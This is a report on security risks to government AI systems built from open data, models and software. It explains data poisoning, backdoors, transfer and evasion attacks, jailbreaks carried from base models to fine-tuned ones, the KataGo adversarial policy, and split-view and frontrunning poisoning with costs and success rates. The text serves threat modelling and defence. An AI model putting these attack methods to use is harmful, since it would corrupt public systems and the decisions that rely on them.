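# Risks of relying on open-source data and environments for government AI systems

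## What government AI systems take from open sources

Government agencies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely from material they did not make. Some of it is open-source data, meaning data that anyone can obtain, such as web pages, Wikipedia, published news and public datasets. The rest is the open environment, meaning the publicly available software, model collections, simulators and training tasks that engineers use to build, test and run a system. Using this material saves agencies a great deal of work, but attackers can study the same material for weaknesses and can sometimes alter it before an agency collects it.

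### A document assistant, piece by piece

RAGAL is an assistant for the support staff of AFIR, the Romanian agency that administers European Union rural-development funds. Mușetoiu (2026) describes it in *RAGAL* from inside the agency's IT department. Staff ask it about procedures, and it looks up how colleagues solved similar problems and drafts database corrections, which a technician reviews and runs. Mușetoiu worked under a strict rule that none of the agency's text could be sent to an outside service, even to generate test questions. The rule does not restrict what the agency brings in, and nearly everything in the system except the agency's own documents and tickets came from outside.

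RAGAL runs language models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, including Google's Gemma 3, and AFIR pretrained none of them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Gemma 3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computer. This is how AFIR keeps its text in-house. The download does not include the text Google trained the model on.

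Outsiders can see what such text looks like only when a model's makers disclose it. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies 76.1% of it, drawn from whatever about three billion web pages contained when they were copied. Academic PDFs supply 13.6%, and code from the programmers' site GitHub supplies 6.89%. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that uses the same mix, lists the remainder: mathematical text at 2.56%, scientific preprints at 0.86% and English Wikipedia at 0.04% (some 2.7 billion tokens).

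Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a particular job. AFIR fine-tuned its search component, the open model bge-m3, on 4,835 pairs of problem and solution from its own support tickets. The right ticket then appeared among the first ten results for 85% of test questions, up from 66.3%. But the search of formal documents got worse, so Mușetoiu used Gemma 3 to generate questions about those documents and added 1,962 of them to the training set. More than a quarter of AFIR's in-house examples therefore contained text from a downloaded model.

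Retrieval means looking up documents when answering a question, so that a model can use text it never trained on. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how the documents are usually prepared. Software extracts the text, splits it into passages, converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers that puts passages of similar meaning near one another) and stores the vectors in a database. When a question arrives, the system fetches the nearest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. AFIR's store holds 24,914 passages, all but 815 of them from support tickets. Other assistants also search the web, so a page written by a stranger can reach the model as soon as the search finds it.

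All of this runs on ordinary software. RAGAL uses Ollama to run the models, PostgreSQL with the pgvector add-on to store the vectors, Redis to hold temporary data, FastAPI and Streamlit to provide the web service and its screens, and Tesseract to read scanned pages. Each of these depends on further packages, many of which install automatically from public registries such as PyPI. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines these dependencies in a reference set of 48 open-source AI projects. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing indirect dependencies as well gives 11,508 packages, and the total comes to about 392 million lines of code.

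Daily use can add another inflow, since many systems record questions, answers and users' ratings and feed them into later rounds of training.

| Stage | Open components | Examples | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, papers, code | Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | Site owners and authors; for Wikipedia, almost anyone |
| Choice of model | Open weights from a model hub | Gemma 3, bge-m3 | The publisher; anyone can upload an altered copy under another name |
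| Fine-tuning | Public or machine-written examples | Questions that Gemma 3 wrote for AFIR | Contributors to the dataset; the maker of the model that wrote the examples |
| Retrieval | Web pages, news, files from the public | Results of a web search | Whoever writes the page or file |
| Software | Libraries, databases, tools for running models | Ollama, PostgreSQL, FastAPI | Maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account |
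| Testing | Public benchmarks and simulators | HELM, a set of language-model tests | The benchmark's maintainers |

### Why agencies build this way

Cost is the most obvious reason governments take models from open sources. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, only a few organisations pretrain models because it takes so many resources, and everyone else starts from a finished model. AFIR developed its assistant on one laptop, and the last fine-tuning run took 72 minutes. Eight Dutch ministries, with about 26,500 civil servants between them, signed up for a shared government chatbot, vlam-chat, before its 2026 launch. NL Digital Government says sharing it lets them split hosting and development costs, and names privacy, security and digital autonomy as the aims.

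Avoiding dependence on foreign suppliers has become a reason in itself for governments to use open-source AI. BärGPT, the assistant that CityLAB Berlin offers for public-sector work, uses only open-source components and can run in a government data centre. *Government AI GENAI*, from Japan's Digital Agency, lists the release of the agency's own assistant as open-source software in April 2026, a pilot for 180,000 employees from May, and a trial of Japanese models from July. *Open and European language models* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, calls adopting such models essential to the Dutch government's digital sovereignty.

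Openness also lets an agency test models before choosing one. Mușetoiu compared bge-m3 with two newer search models on 300 questions from AFIR's own tickets and found that neither newer model was better, which no public Romanian benchmark had predicted. Inspection is less useful for trained models than for programs, which an engineer can read line by line, because nobody can work out what a model will do just by reading its parameters.

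### Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and surrogates

Poisoning means planting or altering data so that a system that learns from or retrieves it behaves as the attacker wants. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of an antivirus program that learns from the files it encounters. An attacker who plans to release malware first circulates harmless code that resembles it. The program learns to classify such code as safe, and later classifies the malware as safe too.

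*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "poisoning" more narrowly, only for interference with training. It treats tampering with the documents that a finished system reads as a separate capability. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful for choosing sources because one altered web page can end up in both a training set and a search result.

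A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. Lohn imagines a manufacturing company whose automatic ordering system learns from past monthly demand. An attacker alters the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, Syria receives half its usual oil for tanks the next month. The system works normally until the attacker arranges a screw shipment of that size. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a good trigger is rare in ordinary operation, because a common one would worsen the model's everyday results and make users suspicious.

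An evasion attack alters a model's input without changing the model itself. Lohn's primer uses a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building, which a common image classifier labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After an attack program made changes to the photograph that a person would struggle to notice, the classifier labelled the building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The program needed no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

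The attack was so quick because Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier to practise on. A copy or near-copy used this way is called a surrogate model. Lohn compares it to a crashed spy drone that an enemy recovers and uses to design camouflage against similar drones. An evasion attack prepared on a surrogate and then used against the real target is called a transfer attack. Lohn judged that the doctored picture of Healy Hall had a good chance of fooling other classifiers too, though getting them to label it "triceratops" specifically would have been harder.

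Attackers can carry out poisoning and evasion without breaking into a network. The choice of sources is a security decision mainly because network security does not help when harmful material arrives through ordinary data collection.

### Reading, writing and predicting

TNO points out that "open source" has no universally accepted definition for AI. The term combines three properties that an attacker would distinguish: anyone can read the material, anyone can write to it, and anyone can predict when and how others will collect it.

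Being able to read a system's training data or weights helps an attacker evade it. The attacker can use the training data to build a surrogate model, or use the model itself if its weights are open. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how researchers put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign and made a semi-autonomous vehicle's image classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. They had access to the training data and the algorithm. A later team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had access to neither, but still got a classifier to label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter. Secrecy therefore does not rule out evasion, though read access makes it easier and more exact. Read access also gives some help with poisoning, since an attacker may want to train a trial model to check that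 the poison works.

An attacker can poison training data by adding to it, even without being able to read it. Google does not publish the mail that its Gmail spam filter learns from, but anybody can add to that mail by sending some. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of messages in several attempts to corrupt the filter. They also describe two other real cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under a day by talking to it, and somebody submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. An attacker has far less opportunity to poison a model that is trained once and then frozen, and Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning in general as difficult to carry out in the real world.

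Planting false content in a training set is easier when an attacker can predict what will be copied or when. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies the page for a training set. But *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wikipedia's official snapshots copied articles in a documented, fixed order. An attacker could therefore forecast to the minute when a given article would be copied and edit it just before. The editors would still undo the change, but the snapshot would keep it. Some image datasets are predictable because their publishers distribute a list of web addresses, from which users later download the pictures themselves. The list shows an attacker which pages to take over.

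The three properties need different remedies. If a publisher supplies a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does), a user can detect later tampering, but an attacker can still read the files and train a surrogate model on them. Taking snapshots in random order defeats timed edits but doesn't help when the attacker owns the page. The properties also matter more to some agencies than to others. Readable training data is a serious problem for a camera that an enemy wants to fool. For AFIR's assistant, which answers questions from the agency's own staff, it is more useful to know who can write to the tickets, the models and the software.

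### Attackers, and how the worry arose

Who is likely to attack a system depends on what it decides. Lohn sees little incentive to attack a film recommender but a great deal to attack national security systems, whose adversaries have money and patience. An agency that pays out subsidies might reasonably worry more about a dishonest applicant than about a foreign intelligence service. Carlini and colleagues found their attack methods workable even for a fairly unskilled attacker with a small budget. Ordinary thieves also target open-source software. Early in 2026, attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a package that many AI applications use, and stole cloud passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. *Open-Source Datasets*, an essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, warns that China could release fabricated datasets for American intelligence agencies to collect,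 though it cites no case of this.

Military researchers raised the problem before agencies had chatbots. In 2018 the defence news site Breaking Defense, in *Big Bad Data*, reported on a conference where officials from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency spoke about AI and data. Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, told the reporter, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." The article added that this danger was widespread because good data was scarce and many projects shared the same datasets, and that an enemy might go further and supply false data. Deborah Frincke, then the NSA's research director, was willing to use outside algorithms ("If somebody else can do it, I don't want to be doing it") but was much more guarded about data, which she called precious.

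Policy papers followed, including Marcus Comiter's for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service briefing and Lohn's primer in late 2020. In 2021, CSET's *Poison in the Well* focused on the datasets and models that developers share. Much of the technical research behind these warnings had assumed that an attacker could get bad data into a training set, and studied the effects. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues examined whether an attacker could do this in practice. They found that ten popular datasets were vulnerable, but knew of no case in which anyone had yet poisoned a dataset of that scale.

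## Working out what an attacker can learn from open components

Choosing sources safely starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can find out about it. An agency can learn much of what an attacker could find by running the same searches. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists such searches under reconnaissance. These include reading a victim's published research, its websites and the repositories that hold its software. ATLAS also has an entry for collecting public datasets and models that the victim may have used.

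For AFIR's assistant, such a search would turn up nearly everything except the agency's own documents and support tickets, because Mușetoiu's article names the models and software, and anyone can download them. Other agencies may reveal similar details in tenders, job advertisements and conference talks. Lohn notes that even when an agency has published nothing, attackers can make an educated guess about the model inside a system, or break into the company that designed it. Collecting the material takes no special skill. According to the essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, a Chinese agency need only visit GitHub, Hugging Face or Kaggle to obtain American public datasets.

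Security researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture (the design of the network) and its parameters. A black-box attacker can send the system inputs and see its answers, but knows nothing about how it works inside. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the inside. An outsider who studies open components is usually in this position, knowing which base model or training data an agency used but not having the finished model's parameters.

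Published studies do not use these labels consistently. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, call an attacker who gets no feedback from the target "no-box". Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, call this kind of attacker "black-box". Anyone comparing success rates should check what the researchers let the attacker see.

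### The steps of a transfer attack

A transfer attack on an image classifier runs as follows:

1. The attacker obtains the target's training dataset or base model, or the nearest public equivalent.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the dataset, or uses the base model itself as the surrogate.
3. A program alters an image, little by little, until the surrogate gets it wrong.
4. The attacker gives the altered image to the real system.

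Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, write the search for the altered image as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, f is the surrogate and δ is the change the attacker makes. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker adjusts the image to increase the loss, rather than adjusting the model's parameters to reduce it as engineers do in training. The condition on the right limits the change in any pixel value to ε, which keeps the alteration hard to see. Typical values of ε are 8/255 and 16/255, or about 3% and 6% of the range from darkest to brightest.

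The standard way to solve this is to take many small steps:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(f(x_i),y)\big)$$

At each step the program computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. It then brightens or darkens each pixel by a small amount, α, in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds ε. The attacker needs a surrogate because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer uses a variant that moves the image towards an example of that answer.

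The more closely two models' gradients align, the better an image altered to fool one model works on the other. Peng and colleagues compared a radar model trained on simulated images with eleven models trained on real ones. The gradient similarity was weak but mostly positive, which was enough for an attacker to exploit.

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) explains this less mathematically. A machine learning system learns patterns from its dataset and then looks for them in new inputs, so an attacker who knows the patterns can imitate or disrupt them. Comiter compares this to the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up across the Channel from Calais before D-Day, which had the shapes and markings that German analysts looked for. Comiter also argues that one shared dataset exposes every system built on it. An attacker can train a single surrogate model and try the resulting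 attacks on all of them.

Researchers have known for about a decade that attacks can transfer between models. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) cites 2016 work on altered inputs that misled models with different architectures or training data, and 2017 work on training substitute models to attack targets whose parameters and data were hidden.

### How much each piece of knowledge helps

Mamede and colleagues measured separately how useful each piece of knowledge is to an attacker. They trained 60 detectors of deepfakes (faces that AI has generated or manipulated), one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then prepared attacks on each detector and tried them on all the others. The attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector they were prepared on, but the average success rate against the other detectors was 7.21% for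 one attack method, AutoAttack, and 19.52% for another, CW-EOT.

| What surrogate and target share | Rise in success, AutoAttack | Rise in success, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |

Hiding the training data would therefore help a good deal against CW-EOT attacks but little against AutoAttack. An agency cannot know in advance which an attacker will use.

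The low averages are also less reassuring because an attacker can prepare many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues calculated how often attacks would succeed if the attacker used the best available surrogate for each image. Success averaged 64.48%, even with every surrogate excluded that had the target's architecture or its complete set of training fakes. This is an upper limit, since a real attacker would need some feedback from the target to find out which version of each image worked.

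Preparing an attack on several surrogate models at once also helps the attacker. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes image attacks on AI agents that are supposed to keep to a price limit. Attacks prepared on a single open model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks prepared on both models together succeeded 41% of the time, and adding more models raised this only to 45%. The paper also found that success fell from 82% to between 39% and 52% when the target used a different image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers. It describes these figures as rounded and the encoder test as preliminary.

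The case closest to most government systems is a public base model that an agency has fine-tuned on private data. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight open language models for five tasks, such as mathematics and programming. They then tested jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce answers its makers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks prepared on the public base model with one standard method were between about a third and a little over half as successful against the fine-tuned model as those prepared with full access to it.

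The private fine-tuning had removed a large part of the risk, but a better attack restored much of it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of the base model, as an attacker could, and recorded which jailbreaks worked on both the base model and the copies. The jailbreaks that carried over produced a recognisable pattern in the base model's internal calculations. A program then searched for new prompts that produced the same pattern, using only the base model to score each candidate. For each of the eight base models, the new prompts succeeded in more than half of attempts on average. Methods that used no knowledge of the base model generally did far worse.

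Two other studies found that attacks prepared on one version of a model are much less effective on another. *Snare* (2026) reports that text attacks prepared on a base model failed after fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on. But *Snare* is a study of defenses, so ordinary fine-tuning for an office task may protect less. *TRAP* (2026) uses a printed patch in the camera's view to attack models that control robots. A patch prepared on one version of MolmoAct succeeded 48% of the time on that version and 18% of the time on a sibling version. For a second model, InstructVLA, success dropped from 33% to 9%.

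### Closed commercial models

Attackers can use open components to fool closed commercial models, so a vendor's secrecy may not protect an agency that rents one. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three open image encoders as stand-ins for the closed models. With these, they altered the first picture in each of 1,000 pairs so that a closed model would describe it as if it were the second. A separate AI model judged whether the descriptions matched. The attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. With only one encoder, the figures fell to 6%, 14% and 23%. Switching on the models' step-by-step reasoning made little difference, probably because the attack corrupts what the model sees before reasoning starts.

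In the same tests, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B resisted better than any of the closed models, and attacks on it succeeded 28% of the time. This does not make it the safer choice, because Yuan and colleagues treated it as if it were closed, while a real attacker could download its weights and develop the attack directly on them.

Replacing a model can make an attacker's existing work less effective, but on this record the benefit lasts for months rather than years. In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. About a year later, Yuan and colleagues ran that method on GPT-5.4 and it succeeded 23.4% of the time, though the two studies may not have scored success in the same way. Their own method nearly doubled that rate using the same three open encoders. By October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented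 Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) had reported an average success rate of 66.7% across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The attacks also work outside the laboratory. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that the ordinary browser versions of chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described an altered photograph of a pizza in terms of elephants.

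Engineers sometimes harden a model by training it on altered inputs, a technique called adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that hardened models made better surrogates for developing attacks than ordinary ones. An agency that publishes a hardened model may therefore be giving attackers a better tool against other people's systems.

### A vehicle recogniser trained on MSTAR

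Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, and it works at night and through cloud. Military analysts use software to recognise vehicles in these pictures. MSTAR is a set of such pictures, mostly of military vehicles, that US defence researchers collected in the 1990s and made public. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) describes it as a universal library for research on radar target recognition, and notes that researchers who study attacks also use it widely.

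If an agency trains a vehicle recogniser on MSTAR, an adversary can download the same images, train a surrogate model and look for ways to make one vehicle resemble another. The adversary can also learn from the dataset which confusions are likely. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) found that altered images of a given vehicle type were mostly assigned to the same two to five wrong categories, regardless of the attack or model. Most altered images of the D7, a bulldozer, were mistaken for a ZIL-131 truck, a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun or a T-62 tank.

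The best measurement of how much keeping data private would hinder an attacker comes from SAMPLE, a related dataset released by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It pairs 1,345 real radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated versions. Peng and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, used it to attack eleven recognisers trained on the real images. The best attack succeeded 79.53% of the time when the surrogate model was trained on the same real images, and 42.50% of the time when it was trained only on simulated ones. Each of the six attack methods they compared lost more than 40% of its success rate.

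Keeping the real images private would roughly halve the danger, but the attacker in this case owns the vehicles and could still simulate the images. Peng and colleagues point out that such an attacker knows the shape and materials of its own equipment, and can work out the radar's frequency and viewing angle from intelligence and from the signals it receives.

| Component | What it reveals | What would hide it |
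|---|---|---|
| MSTAR training images | The patterns the recogniser has learned; enough to train a surrogate | Training on unpublished radar images |
| List of vehicle types | Which wrong answers are possible and which are likely | Keeping the list confidential, though real likenesses between vehicles remain |
| Network architecture | Which surrogate will match best | Not naming it, though attackers can try all the common ones |
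| Public pretrained weights | Weaknesses that survive fine-tuning | Pretraining privately, at much greater cost |
| Radar frequency and viewing angle | How to simulate the missing images | Very little, since an adversary can measure the signals |
| The recogniser's answers | Whether an attack worked; material for copying the model | Keeping answers inside the agency |
| Papers and contracts | The names of the other components | Review before publication |

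Adding private images to MSTAR would help less than replacing it, because the attacker could still reproduce the public part. The attacker also faces a practical obstacle, because hiding a real tank requires changing the radar echoes themselves, whereas the experiments on SAMPLE changed pixels in finished images. Researchers have proposed doing this with jamming equipment or added reflectors, but the success rates above do not measure how well it would work in the field.

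### KataGo and the risk from open environments

An open environment can give an attacker somewhere to practise. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is a clear example. Its developers publish the program, its trained networks and earlier versions saved during training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this material to train an adversarial policy, a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo.

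The attack on the Go-playing program KataGo used grey-box access, which in this case meant that the attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The attacking program used the network to predict KataGo's replies when choosing its own moves. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The finished attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting of 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far the program searches ahead. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker does not play Go well, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most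 of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker also beat other programs without retraining, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time. Researchers found the weakness by studying an open system, but other players have since exploited it in FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

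KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker lost all 50 games in one test against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first, they put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from the original architecture. Newly trained attackers beat every defence. The table combines these results with figures from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

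| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version, searching further | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on more attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds of retraining, one new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack took few resources. *ResTNet* (2024), which combines two types of network, also greatly reduced the success rate of the existing ring attack, which had averaged 70.44%. But each defence covered known attacks and generalised poorly to new ones. Tseng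 and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

An agency that trains a drone controller or a wargaming program in a public simulator, and then releases the trained program, would let attackers practice against it in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so their win rates don't predict how often attacks on other systems would succeed. But the method needs only a copy of the target and an environment to run it in. Withholding the trained program keeps that copy from attackers, even if the simulator stays public.

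### Whether secrecy is worth anything

Many security engineers would object to this secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Engineers have since applied the idea to security in general, and they distrust any system that is safe only while its design stays secret. Openness also lets outsiders check a system for faults. The experiments give the objection some support. Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding a detector's architecture and training data does not show that the detector can resist attack.

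Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers because a cipher has a key, which is small, easy to change and enough to protect the system when everything else is public. A neural network has no small part that, if kept secret, makes the rest safe to publish, and the Go results show how hard it is to build a network that can withstand an informed attacker. The principle is still the right rule for testing. An agency should have its testers attack the system with full knowledge of it, and should not treat a failed attack by someone without that knowledge as proof of safety. Once the system is in operation, secrecy can add some further protection.

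How much open components help an attacker depends on who can use the system. An attacker who knows nothing about a model but can query it can still alter an input, watch how the answer changes, keep the alterations that help and repeat. With enough queries, an attacker can also record many inputs and answers and train a near-copy of the model on them, which is called model extraction. Lohn warns that a stolen copy makes every other kind of attack easier, because the attacker then has a surrogate fitted to the target.

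Hiding the name of the base model gives little protection to a chatbot open to the public. The agency can slow attackers by limiting the number of queries, watching for long runs of similar inputs and returning answers without confidence scores. A military radar recogniser is much better protected, since outsiders cannot send it images and read the results. AFIR's assistant is somewhere in between, because only staff can query it, but a dishonest employee could do so many times.

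Withholding a system's data and weights offers measurable protection when outsiders cannot query the system. In the radar, robot and standard jailbreak experiments, attackers who lacked the target's own data or weights were about two-fifths to three-quarters less successful. This protection is especially useful when an attacker gets only one attempt, but it is not enough for a system in which a single failure would be disastrous.

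None of these experiments measured how long withholding data protects a model. The protection ends at once if someone leaks the data, captures the equipment or publishes a careless paper, and the agency cannot take back what it has released. It also weakens as attack methods improve. KataGo was public for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring weakness, but the first repair lasted only a few months once researchers were looking for a way round it. An agency would be prudent to treat a withheld dataset as a temporary advantage and to review it whenever it retrains the model or a better attack appears.

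The threat model should therefore list every public component as known to the attacker. For each private component, it should state who could disclose it and what the agency would do the day after a disclosure. The best response often relies on safeguards outside the AI model. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The car can still stop safely if its radar detects crossing traffic, or if its rules forbid it to enter a blind junction at speed.

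## How public training data is poisoned and how much poison it takes

An outsider can poison a training set without breaking into anything, because the people who assemble large datasets copy material from websites they do not control. The attacker only has to get something onto a page before the dataset builders copy it. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two dependable methods, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a less dependable but much broader method, posting comments on other people's pages.

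### Web addresses that change hands

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that list the web addresses of pictures. Publishers list addresses instead of supplying the pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Users may download the pictures years after the list came out, when some of the domain names have lapsed. Anyone can buy a lapsed name and put a new picture at the old address, so users receive a picture the publisher never saw, under the original caption.

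Buying lapsed domains was cheap when Carlini and colleagues priced it in 2022 and 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, released in 2021, and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of face photographs from 2014. Even new datasets were exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, control of 0.1% of its pictures was already for sale at under $1,000.

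Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still used these lists by buying six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logging the requests that arrived. They served no pictures, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter reject a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

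Dataset maintainers have since partly fixed this problem. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a hash of each picture, and Carlini and colleagues gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check the hashes. Users have to turn that option on. FaceScrub had hashes all along, but nearly all the scripts used to download it ignored them. Checking also discards harmless pictures, since a hash changes even when a website resizes a picture. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first published their warning had no hashes.

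According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), LAION's developers withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and in August 2024 they released a version without the links to that material. This is the best-known change to a LAION dataset, and it was unrelated to poisoning.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

In frontrunning, the attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot, which is possible because articles are copied in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when most articles in the English edition would be copied. In 18 months of edit history, they also found that about a third of reversals of bad edits came more than an hour later. From these findings, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of articles.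 They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would have kept a real attacker well below that figure.

Of 35 other Wikipedia language editions that the team examined, 22 were more exposed than English, and the median estimate was 8.2%. Small editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Governments that work in other languages have more reason to worry, because multilingual training sets often rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

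Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They calculated that editors would catch 90% of vandalism with a day's delay, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay.

The snapshots have changed since then. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, ended the mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and began publishing a new set of exports alongside the old ones, according to a task log (Wikimedia, 2026). The new exports draw on a table of current pages that Wikimedia updates daily. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives the purpose as reliable service and does not present the change as a defence against poisoning. The older system still produces "pages-articles", a file of article text that many tools use.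 The 6.5% estimate describes the process in 2022, and an agency should not apply it to the new exports or assume that they prevent poisoning.

### Comments on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, where an attacker cannot tell which pages a developer will eventually use. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would get through anyway. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted text in saved copies of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters used for Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a page picked at random would carry the planted text into the training set:

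$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only a few thousand comments.

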